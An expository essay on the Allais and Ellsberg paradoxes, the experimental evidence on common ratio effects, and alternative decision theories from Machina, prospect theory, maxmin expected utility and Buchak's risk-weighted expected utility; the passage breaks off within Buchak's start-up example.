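# Challenges to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: Allais, Ellsberg and risk-weighted expected utility

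## The expected utility axioms and the choices that break them

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of rational choice between options whose outcomes are uncertain. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is to the agent, and a lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. According to the theory, a rational agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this rule in the eighteenth century. It owes its present standing to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* from a few conditions on preferences that seem hard to dispute.

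People disputed the axioms almost at once. In *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, the French economist Maurice Allais (1953) described a pair of choices that many careful people make and that no assignment of utilities can reproduce. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described another pair that no assignment of probabilities can reproduce. It is hard to work out which condition each pair breaks, partly because the people who first argued about it, including Allais, were not always careful.

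### Four axioms and a theorem

The usual modern list has four axioms, all of them about one agent's preferences. Completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries: she prefers one of them, or she is indifferent. Transitivity means that her comparisons line up, so that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. Continuity concerns three lotteries that she ranks A over B over C. Some mixture of A and C, at some probability, must then be exactly as good to her as B. (This fails for somebody who thinks an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however slim, is worth a dollar.)

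Suppose an agent must choose between two packages before a biased coin is tossed. If the coin lands heads, which has probability p, the first package gives her lottery A and the second gives her lottery B. If it lands tails, both give her a third lottery, C. Independence is the condition that she prefers the first package to the second exactly when she prefers A to B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. *The Early Debates*, a history of the period on the HET Website, credits Jacob Marschak (1950) and Paul Samuelson (1952) with first proposing it, and Edmond Malinvaud (1952) with showing that the original axioms already implied it.

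An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. A theorist works out the utilities from the agent's preferences among lotteries, not from a prior measure of how much she enjoys money.

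An example with $5M and $0 as the best and worst outcomes shows how the axioms imply expected utility. By continuity, there is some chance of $5M, with $0 otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as $1M for sure. If that chance is 80%, we assign $1M a utility of 0.8, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $5M has utility 1. By independence, the axiom Allais attacked, replacing $1M in any lottery with this 80% chance of $5M makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Replacing every intermediate prize in the same way leaves only $5M and $0. The total chance of $5M is then the sum of each original prize's probability times its utility. The agent prefers a greater chance of the best prize, so she ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

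The swap puts one lottery inside another, so it also assumes that the result can be treated as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied. Philippe Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls this the principle of compound lotteries and points out that early writers mostly built it into their mathematics without stating it.

The resulting ranking is linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to $1M adds the same amount of expected utility whether the chance of $1M goes from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%. Marschak represented lotteries over three possible prizes as points in a triangle, where indifference curves connect lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Independence makes these curves straight, because an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two. It also makes them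 parallel, because mixing two equally good lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the segment between them without changing its direction, and she must still be indifferent between its ends. The other three axioms alone would allow the curves to bend or to have different slopes in different parts of the triangle.

Some early critics thought independence absurd because goods complement one another, but the outcomes of a single lottery exclude each other and so cannot be complements. HET Website illustrates this with travel agencies. Suppose you prefer a ticket to Paris to a ticket to London, and each agency now offers an 80% chance of its ticket and a 20% chance of a book of vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers would make the London agency more attractive if they came on top of the ticket, but they replace it, so anyone who wins them has no ticket to combine them with. A critic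 of independence has to argue that what might have happened matters to the value of what does happen or, as Allais held, that the agent may reasonably judge a lottery as a whole.

### Why risk aversion is not a counterexample

Many people would take $400,000 for sure over a coin toss between $1M and nothing, though the toss is worth $500,000 on average. Expected utility theory allows this preference. None of the four axioms restricts the shape of the utility function, and if it flattens out as money increases, the agent will accept lower average winnings in exchange for safety. Suppose her utility is the square root of the dollars she gains. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 500, and so does $250,000 for certain, so she would be willing to trade the toss for half its average value.

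Even extreme caution is therefore no objection to the theory. The curvature of the utility function accounts entirely for caution of this kind, and a more curved function produces more of it. A counterexample has to be a set of choices that no utility function fits.

### Allais's four lotteries

Allais stated his lotteries in francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million (the smaller was worth about $285,000 at the time). Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses the now customary $1M and $5M. The lotteries can be pictured as drawing one ticket at random from a hundred numbered tickets.

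| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

The agent chooses between L1 and L2, and separately between L3 and L4. Many people prefer L1, the sure $1M, to L2, and L4, the 10% chance of $5M, to L3, the 11% chance of $1M. These are the Allais preferences. Each choice looks sensible on its own. L1 avoids the risk of ending up with nothing. In the second choice, the agent will probably end up with nothing either way, so it seems reasonable to accept a slightly smaller chance of a much bigger prize.

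Since the zero and the unit of utility are free, set u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1. Only u($5M) is left to find.

L1 has expected utility 1. L2 has 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89. Preferring L1 therefore requires

1 > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89, which gives u($5M) < 1.1.

L3 has expected utility 0.11, and L4 has 0.10 × u($5M). Preferring L4 therefore requires

0.10 × u($5M) > 0.11, which gives u($5M) > 1.1.

No value of u($5M) can satisfy both conditions. Anyone who picks L1 on expected utility grounds must think that the extra four million adds less than a tenth of the utility that the first million added, and anyone who picks L4 must think it adds more than a tenth. The square-root agent, for whom u($5M) is about 2.24, takes L2 and L4. A much more cautious agent could take L1 and L3. The theory allows either pair, but no degree of caution yields L1 and L4.

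The table shows the source of the clash. In its last column, L1 and L2 both pay $1M, and L3 and L4 both pay $0. Without that column, the two choices are identical: $1M on all eleven remaining tickets, or $5M on ten of them and nothing on one. By independence, the agent should ignore that column when choosing. More formally, let A be $1M for sure, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise nothing. L1 is an 11% chance of A and an 89% chance of $1M, and L2 is the same with B in place of A. L3 and L4 match L1 and L2, except that the 89% chance is of $0. If L1 is better than L2, then by independence A must be at least as good as B, and so L3 must be at least as good as L4.

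The moves from L1 to L2 and from L3 to L4 are also the same step through Marschak's triangle. Each shifts eleven percentage points of probability away from $1M, ten to $5M and one to $0. An agent whose preferences are linear in probability will always favor this step, always oppose it, or always be indifferent to it, whatever the starting lottery. For people with Allais preferences, whether the step is an improvement depends on the starting lottery.

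A forgotten example from 1952 suggests that the certainty in L1 is not all that attracts them. Morlat, an engineer-economist at Électricité de France, imagined a gamble with a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs. You may raise the 2,000 francs to a million by moving one percentage point of probability from the 1,000 francs to the guillotine. Mongin reports from the record that many people decline. But if the gamble starts with a 49% chance of the guillotine and a 1% chance of 1,000 francs, the same people accept the trade, because 49% and 50% seem to them much the same risk of death. This pattern breaks independence just as Allais's does, although neither choice includes a safe option.

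Whether Allais preferences contradict independence depends on how the axiom is worded. Axiom systems often use a weaker form: if the agent strictly prefers A to B, she strictly prefers the mixture with A to the mixture with B. Gustafsson notes that Allais preferences alone do not contradict this form, because they leave open that the agent is indifferent between A and B. They do contradict the form given above, and they contradict the four axioms together whichever form is used, because the four axioms entail expected utility.

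The other concerns the principle of compound lotteries. Rewriting L2 as "an 11% chance of B, otherwise $1M" treats a two-stage gamble as identical to a one-stage gamble. Someone who denied this could have Allais preferences and keep independence for genuinely two-stage gambles. Strictly, then, the choices show only that at least one of the assumptions must be given up. Mongin observes that most theorists blamed independence, partly for convenience, since alternative theories are easier to build that way. Still, multiplying probabilities through is ordinary arithmetic to anyone who knows the probability calculus, and Allais was interested in just such people, so it seems fair to follow the majority.

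### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's example states every probability, but most choices in life come without stated probabilities, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not apply to them as it stands. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, the agent chooses among acts whose payoffs depend on which event occurs, and the theorist infers her probabilities from her choices. If she would rather bet on red than on black for the same $100 prize, she considers red more probable. This inference is sound only if her choices are consistent in the ways Savage's postulates specify.

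The axiom that matters here is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same payoff in some event, the value of that payoff should not affect an agent's preference between them. Ellsberg gives the rationale. Suppose she would not prefer the second act to the first if she knew that the event would not occur. If she knew that it would occur, she would have no reason to prefer the second act either, since the payoffs are then equal. So she should not prefer it when she does not know. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

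An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent considers four bets.

| | Red (30) | Black (60 with yellow) | Yellow (60 with black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer Bet I, on red, to Bet II, on black. They also prefer Bet IV, against red, to Bet III, against black. These are the Ellsberg preferences. The preferred bets are attractive because their probabilities of winning are known, 1/3 for Bet I and 2/3 for Bet IV. Bet II could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3, and Bet III with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

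Set the utility of $100 at 1 and of $0 at 0, so that each bet's expected utility is simply its probability of winning. Preferring Bet I to Bet II requires

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring Bet IV to Bet III requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which gives P(black) > P(red).

For an expected utility maximizer to prefer Bets I and IV, red would have to be both more and less probable than black. With Allais's choices, one could at least look for a utility function that fits them. Here there are only two prizes, so changing the utility function can't help, and no assignment of probabilities fits the preferences. The yellow column plays the same role as tickets 12–100 in Allais's table. Bets I and II both pay $0 there, and Bets III and IV both pay $100, so by the sure-thing principle the agent should ignore it. A smaller group of people prefer Bet II to Bet I and Bet III to Bet IV,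 which also violates the principle.

Ellsberg also had a version with two urns of 100 balls, each ball either red or black. One urn is known to be split fifty-fifty, and the other has an unknown mix. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the fifty-fifty urn. The same contradiction follows, because red and black cannot both be more probable in one urn than in the other. Showing people a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black or two of each, made them only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it.

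Ellsberg called what people were reacting to ambiguity, a quality of information that depends on how much of it there is, how reliable it is, and whether it conflicts. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown, which is different from a dislike of risk. Bet I has known probabilities but is still risky, since it loses two times in three. A simple fear of the worst outcome can't explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same worst outcome and the same best one.

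### What each example is evidence against

The two examples break closely related but different rules, though the two tables can make the rules look the same. The sure-thing principle is about events, whereas independence is about probabilities. Ellsberg remarked that if the probabilities were known, Savage's postulates would amount to Samuelson's version of independence, but Mongin shows that conflating the two principles causes trouble. Allais himself directed his example at "Savage's independence principle", although his lotteries specify only probabilities and so bear on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom.

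Savage added the numbered tickets, which turn the lotteries into acts in one convenient way among many. The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that L4's ten winning tickets could just as well be 91–100. L4 would still be a 10% chance of $5M, but L3 and L4 would no longer agree on all of tickets 12–100, so the sure-thing principle would no longer connect the choice between them to the choice between L1 and L2. Independence connects the two choices however the tickets are numbered. The table therefore shows the structure of Allais's example well, but the objection to Allais preferences has to come from independence, together with the view that only the probabilities of the prizes matter.

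The sure-thing principle is the right axiom to question in the Ellsberg case, but Ellsberg preferences also conflict with the assumption that the agent has a single probability for each event. Gustafsson counts both the Allais and Ellsberg patterns as violations of one form of independence, by writing p for the unknown probability that the ball is not yellow and treating each bet as a mixture with probability p. The algebra works, but it assumes that p has a definite value, and a person with Ellsberg preferences does not act as if she had settled on one.

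An agent can commit either violation without the other. One agent might have a precise probability for every event and still have Allais preferences. Another might maximise expected utility whenever she knows the odds, but have Ellsberg preferences when she does not. Ellsberg had roughly this second agent in mind in 1961, since he thought Savage's axioms "unquestionably appropriate" for anybody willing to act on one definite probability distribution.

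### What Allais and Ellsberg were trying to show

Mongin argues that Allais meant his paradox to challenge expected utility as a standard of rational choice, although textbooks usually present it as an experimental finding that people do not maximise expected utility. His best evidence is a six-day conference in Paris in May 1952, where the French national research centre brought together most of the leading figures in the new field of decision theory. Savage and Samuelson defended expected utility, while Allais, Morlat and Pierre Massé attacked it. In the proceedings, participants other than Milton Friedman showed little interest in defending the theory as a description of behaviour. Samuelson said that it was "rather insignificant" for explaining real people, and that he would defend its normative interest. Allais was delighted, and said that the whole problem was whether a rational man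 should follow the rule.

The record of those discussions does not include the famous lotteries. Allais probably tried one or more such problems on Savage in conversation on the fringes of the meeting, and he wrote them up that summer. Savage gave answers that violate expected utility, though he later took them back. In Mongin's reconstruction, the argument of the 1953 article begins with the point that everybody agrees expected utility fails to describe real people, so the question is whether it describes rational ones. Pointing to the axioms cannot settle this, since one can ask the same question about them. An abstract definition of rationality requires that a person's choices form an ordering, that she use objective probabilities where there are any, and that she never choose a lottery when another gives her a better chance of reaching every level of outcome. Expected utility does not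 follow from these requirements. The remaining possibility is to look at the choices of people we already have good reason to call rational. The lotteries are used for this purpose, and prudent people who understand probability choose L1 and L4.

Allais's own later account fits this fairly well. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) recalled a 1952 survey of about a hundred people, chosen for their training in probability so that they could be presumed rational. This choice suggests that he wasn't trying to sample ordinary behaviour. He thought the theory left out how widely a lottery's utilities spread around their average, which can differ greatly between two lotteries with the same average utility. To Allais, this spread was the fundamental psychological element in risk. He said the paradox reflects a preference for "security in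 the neighbourhood of certainty". This preference differs from a curved utility function, which changes how much each prize is worth but still has the agent consider only the average utility.

If Allais's argument works, it shows that a rational person may depart from expected utility. Allais sometimes made the stronger claim that for a very prudent person, obeying the theory could itself be irrational. Mongin thinks that the reasons for choosing L1 and L4 support only the weaker claim on their own. To reach the stronger one, he has to add the premise that the person chooses by general rules she is prepared to answer for, and he admits that this premise is only implicit in Allais's writing. From the late 1970s, and especially after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky took up the lotteries in 1979, economists neglected the argument and treated the lotteries as an empirical refutation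 of the theory.

Ellsberg was more explicit about his aim, which was to identify circumstances in which "many otherwise reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates. The word "wish" matters as much as "tend", because a mistake that people correct once it is pointed out would not have served his purpose. He therefore posed his urn problems as hypothetical questions, mostly to other decision theorists, and asked them to reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms, while Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa violated them, felt guilty and went back to analyse the matter further. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him, violated the axioms and found on reflection that they wanted to keep their choices.

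A few conversations with eminent colleagues are weak evidence of how common these preferences are, and Ellsberg called the conditions "absolutely nonexperimental". The conversations are better evidence that the preferences can survive reflection by people who understand exactly what they are violating. Ellsberg saw that this could mean the postulates are unacceptable as norms in such cases, or only that they fail to predict what reflective people do. He was more interested in the prediction, and supposed that Savage would care more about the norm. Raiffa favoured a third conclusion, that people need more drill in the axioms.

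## Theories that describe how people choose

When economists began to treat people's choices between Allais's four lotteries as an empirical finding, they needed to know how reliable it was and what could replace expected utility as a description of behaviour. Most of the experiments have used a simpler, related set of lotteries that Allais also proposed in 1953.

### How dependable the pattern is

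The common ratio effect is a switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one when all the chances of winning shrink in the same proportion. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, from *Prospect Theory* (1979), people choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four. With u($0) set at 0, an expected utility maximiser takes the sure $3,000 if u($3,000) is greater than 0.80 × u($4,000). She takes the 25% chance of $3,000 if 0.25 × u($3,000) is greater than 0.20 × u($4,000), which is the same condition with both sides divided by four. Yet 80% of the subjects took the sure $3,000 in the first choice, and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. This pattern violates independence because the second pair mixes each lottery in the first with a 75%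 chance of nothing.

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 versions of this experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers. They found the effect in 59.4% of the versions, no effect in 30.1%, and the reverse effect in 10.5%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, report that 78% of the versions are consistent with the effect on a looser count. The evidence from Allais's own problem is weaker. Blavatskyy and colleagues found his pattern in 46.9% of 81 versions, no pattern in 33.3%, and the reverse in 19.8%.

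How often people show these patterns depends a good deal on the experiment's design. The common ratio effect is more frequent when the chances of winning are scaled down a lot, when the two prizes are close together, and when people see plain probabilities instead of frequencies or lotteries in stages. It is also more frequent with large imaginary prizes, but seems less frequent with large real ones. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko found that Allais's pattern tends to reverse when the risky lottery splits probability equally between the best and worst prizes, whereas L2 splits it ten to one.

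More basically, the switch may not reflect people's preferences at all. People who face the same choice twice often answer differently, and McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argued that such noise can produce the switch in people who follow expected utility. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so if the noise stays the same size, people will make more mistakes in the second choice. In the appendix to a 2022 draft, McGranaghan and colleagues imagine a population in which two thirds prefer the safer lottery in both pairs and one third prefer the riskier lottery in both. Suppose the larger group never errs in the first choice but picks at random in the second, while the smaller group never errs. Two thirds of the population will then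 take the safer lottery in the first pair and only one third in the second, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

To avoid this problem, the team asked for valuations instead of choices. A participant might state the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the prize for which a 25% chance is exactly as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal, and if errors in either direction are equally likely, they should cancel out over many answers. Among 900 online participants, the team found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect suggests.

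Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that McGranaghan and colleagues' argument against choice experiments depends on where the noise enters. McGranaghan and colleagues add it to the value of each lottery as a whole, so the agent's momentary preferences nearly always violate independence already. If the noise instead affects how much she values the prizes, she maximises some expected utility on every occasion, and shrinking both lotteries' chances of winning by the same factor should not change how often she picks the safer one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that, with a curved utility function and suitable noise, expected utility is compatible with almost any pair of average valuations. This is a fair warning about the valuation method, but it doesn't readily explain the null result, because McGranaghan and colleagues had already calculated that a utility function of the usual shape,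 with the usual kind of noise, would push average valuations towards showing the effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test for choices, in which a majority must take the safer lottery in the first pair and a majority must take the riskier one in the second. An expected utility maximiser with ordinary noise may choose less consistently in the second pair, but she still picks her preferred lottery at least half the time. Of the 143 versions, 41% show the effect by this test and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data, both figures are 10%.

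The dispute is partly about whether researchers may treat a crowd as a single noisy agent. The strict test would find a violation in the imagined population above, although everyone in it follows expected utility. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general form in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that anyone who allows for that much noise can hardly ever reject expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments with agents whose preferences clearly violate it. Only 3 gave results that such noise could not explain, whereas the strict test detected the violation in 9,727.

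Repeated choices by the same person avoid the problem of inferring individual preferences from group data. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, had 115 students make each choice eleven times and recorded how long they took. People decide slowly when two options seem nearly equal to them. If someone picks one lottery more often than the other, in both her fast and her slow choices, a wide class of noise models implies that she really prefers it. By this criterion, they could identify a preference in almost 90% of cases. In one common ratio problem, 9% of participants preferred the riskier lottery when the alternative was certain, and 61% did when the chances of winning either lottery were reduced by the same factor. Of the three Allais-type problems they tried, two gave smaller gaps, of 15 and 18 percentage points,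 and the third gave no significant gap. This is the best evidence that noise alone can't explain the violations.

Researchers also disagree about which lotteries to test. A third of the 143 common ratio experiments use Kahneman and Tversky's exact probabilities, and 42% of the 81 Allais experiments use Allais's. In their 2026 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues tested twenty combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people. This time they found both effects near the classic probabilities, even with valuations. Across much of the rest, the common ratio effect was modest and the Allais effect was reversed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid concede part of this point, since even their simulated agents who violate expected utility switch in only about a tenth of arbitrarily chosen problems. The effects therefore seem to be real near the classic probabilities, but a theory should not predict them for every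 combination.

### Machina's fanning lines

The American economist Mark Machina, in *"Expected Utility" Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), asked how much of expected utility theory still holds without the independence axiom. His answer is easiest to see in Marschak's triangle, which plots lotteries over three fixed prizes, here $0, $1M and $5M. The horizontal axis shows the probability of $0 and the vertical axis the probability of $5M; the remaining probability is that of $1M. The sure $1M is therefore at the lower left corner, the sure $0 at the lower right, and the sure $5M at the top. Lotteries get better as they move up or to the left.

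L1 is the lower left corner. L2 lies just inside the triangle, 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up. L3 is on the bottom edge, 0.89 to the right, and L4 is on the sloping edge, 0.90 to the right and 0.10 up. The lines from L1 to L2 and from L3 to L4 both have a slope of 10.

The steepness of an indifference line measures caution, since it is the extra probability of $5M that the agent demands for each extra point of probability of $0. Under expected utility, as HET Website derives, this slope is

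[u($1M) − u($0)] / [u($5M) − u($1M)].

Under expected utility, the slope of the indifference lines doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the lines are straight and parallel. The agent takes L1 and L3 if their slope is more than ten, and L2 and L4 if it is less. Machina proposed that the lines fan out, becoming steeper towards better lotteries. If the slope is above ten near L1 and L2 but below ten near L3 and L4, she takes L1 and L4, as Allais's subjects did. Fanning out can explain the common ratio effect in the same way, because the lines joining the two lotteries in each pair are again parallel.

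Disappointment is one possible reason for fanning out. Someone who gets nothing from L2 had a 99% chance of winning at least $1M, while someone who gets nothing from L4 never expected much.

Machina made the idea precise with local utility functions. Just as a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, a smooth ranking of lotteries is nearly an expected utility ranking among lotteries that are very close together. Each lottery therefore has a local utility function whose expected value correctly ranks small changes from that lottery. Expected utility theory uses the same function for every lottery, while Machina lets it vary and hypothesizes that it becomes more risk-averse as the lotteries improve. Many results from expected utility theory still hold. For example, if every local utility function increases with money, the agent always prefers to shift probability from a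 smaller prize to a larger one, and if every local utility function is concave, she is always risk-averse.

The model keeps nearly all of economists' standard tools, which was much of its appeal. But Machina meant the fanning hypothesis to describe behaviour, and it now looks too sweeping. When people show the reverse of Allais's pattern, their indifference curves must be flatter near the sure prize than near the bottom right corner.

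### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed from the psychology of judgement, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of as levels of wealth. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so people tend to be cautious about gains but willing to gamble to escape a sure loss. A loss also matters more to them than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that losses matter about 2.25 times as much, which would explain why somebody might refuse a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100.

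Allais's lotteries offer only gains, so loss aversion doesn't explain people's choices between them unless the reference point moves. Prospect theory has to explain those choices through probability weighting. It replaces each outcome's probability with a decision weight, and people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In the 1979 version, an outcome's weight depends only on its own probability.

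This can make the 1979 formula rank a worse lottery above a better one. Under the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, a 10% probability gets a weight of 0.186 and a 5% probability gets 0.132. A lottery with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99 is plainly worse than a 10% chance of $100, but its two winning outcomes have a total weight of 0.263, so the formula ranks it higher. To deal with such cases, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people first edit their options and throw out any they can see are dominated, meaning that another option is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This is plausible, but it leaves open what happens when people don't notice that an option is dominated.

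The Australian economist John Quiggin had a neater solution in *A Theory of Anticipated Utility* (1982). He ranked the outcomes and weighted cumulative probabilities. If w is the weighting function, then

decision weight of an outcome = w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing better).

In the example, $100 gets w(0.05) = 0.132, and $99 gets w(0.10) − w(0.05) = 0.054. Their total weight is 0.186, the same as for the single 10% chance, so splitting a prize no longer increases its weight, and the lottery containing $99 scores lower, as it should. The weights always add up to one, and shifting probability to a better outcome can never lower a lottery's score. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in their 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, applying it separately to gains and losses. Quiggin was also describing behaviour, but the philosopher Lara Buchak later used weights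 of this form in a theory of rational choice.

The 1992 functions can be tried on a problem from the 1979 article, with prizes in Israeli pounds. People chose between 2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first choice 82% took the sure 2,400, and in the second 83% took the chance of 2,500. For gains, the functions are

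v(x) = x^0.88 and w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61).

Set the value of 2,400 at 1, so that 2,500 is worth (2,500/2,400)^0.88, or about 1.037. The weights needed are w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912. The first lottery then scores

0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 = 0.924,

which is less than the 1 of the sure amount. In the second pair, the chance of 2,500 scores 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346 and the chance of 2,400 scores 0.339, so the preference switches. In both pairs the agent gives up one percentage point of winning for a slightly larger prize. Going from 100% to 99% costs her 0.088 in weight, and going from 34% to 33% costs her only 0.005.

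The same functions also reproduce the $3,000 and $4,000 problem, but they fail on Allais's own prizes:

| Prizes | First pair, safer | First pair, riskier | Second pair, safer | Second pair, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 and 2,500 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.339 | 0.346 |
| $3,000 and $4,000 | 1 | 0.782 | 0.291 | 0.336 |
| $1M and $5M | 1 | 1.493 | 0.195 | 0.768 |

In the last row the agent takes L2 and L4, as any bold expected utility maximiser would, so the most quoted version of the theory does not predict Allais preferences, the most quoted violation of expected utility. The value function's exponent is responsible. The probability weights yield Allais preferences whenever $5M is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1M, a range that is empty under expected utility. But an exponent of 0.88 makes $5M worth 4.12 times as much, and it would have to fall to about 0.24 to bring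 $5M into that range. Tversky and Kahneman had fitted the exponent to prizes of at most a few hundred dollars, so its failure with millions is not surprising.

The 2026 experiments are a more serious problem for cumulative prospect theory. McGranaghan and colleagues show that, with the usual parameters, the theory predicts both the common ratio effect and Allais's pattern at every combination of probabilities. They often found the common ratio effect together with the reverse of Allais's pattern, and changing the exponent of the weighting function does not produce this mixture.

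Kahneman and Tversky accepted expected utility as the standard for rational choice. They offered prospect theory as an account of how people depart from it, not as advice on how to choose.

### Maxmin expected utility

The calculations so far start from stated probabilities, which Ellsberg's urn does not supply. Tversky and Kahneman attached decision weights directly to events in 1992. The Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler took a simpler approach in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). Their agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. She works out an option's expected utility under each distribution, takes the lowest figure as the option's value, and chooses the option with the highest value.

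If she allows for every mix of black and yellow balls, from no black balls to sixty, each bet is worth its lowest possible chance of winning. That is 1/3 for Bet I (red), 0 for Bet II (black), 1/3 for Bet III (red or yellow) and 2/3 for Bet IV (black or yellow). She therefore prefers Bet I to Bet II and Bet IV to Bet III, which are the Ellsberg preferences. The worst case for Bet II has no black balls and the worst case for Bet III has sixty, so no single distribution gives all four values.

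The theory also allows smaller sets of distributions, which avoid the seemingly paranoid refusal to pay a cent for Bet II. If she is confident that the urn holds at least twenty black and twenty yellow balls, she values Bet II at 2/9 and Bet III at 5/9, and still has both preferences. The narrower the set, the smaller her ambiguity aversion, and with a single distribution she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

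Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule by weakening independence. They kept it only for mixtures with an option whose prospects are the same in every event, and added an axiom that allows a preference for hedging. In Ellsberg's two-urn example, an agent may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the urn with the unknown mix. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back, her chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. She may well prefer this to either bet, whereas full independence requires her to be indifferent among all three.

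Where the agent knows all the probabilities, the rule reduces to expected utility, so it cannot explain the Allais choices. It also differs from prospect theory in that some of its supporters argue that departing from Savage's axioms can be rational. Gilboa and Schmeidler have both defended such departures on the ground that a person whose evidence does not single out one probability distribution may reasonably decline to act as if it did.

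## Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak defends departures from expected utility even for people who assign a precise probability to every event. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a perfectly rational agent may use the rank-dependent weights that Quiggin had used to describe behaviour.

### A third attitude

Buchak treats decision theory as an account of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to pursue one's ends well, whatever they are. On the orthodox view, the best means to those ends depend only on how much the agent values each outcome (her utilities) and how likely she thinks each one is (her probabilities). Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds an attitude to risk, which determines how much the worse possibilities count relative to the better ones. Two people with the same utilities and probabilities may therefore differ, one caring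 more about securing a decent result and the other about keeping a very good one possible, and Buchak thinks that neither need be making a mistake. In her view, even an expected utility maximiser has a risk attitude, the neutral one, and needs a reason to think it is rationally required.

This attitude is separate from the curvature of the utility function, since Buchak's agent could value every dollar equally and still be cautious. Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, describes the difference as one between local and global properties of a gamble. Under expected utility, a 10% chance of a million dollars adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else the gamble contains, while for Buchak's agent that amount depends on the rest of the gamble.

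### The formula

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). One can work out its expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far:

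1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

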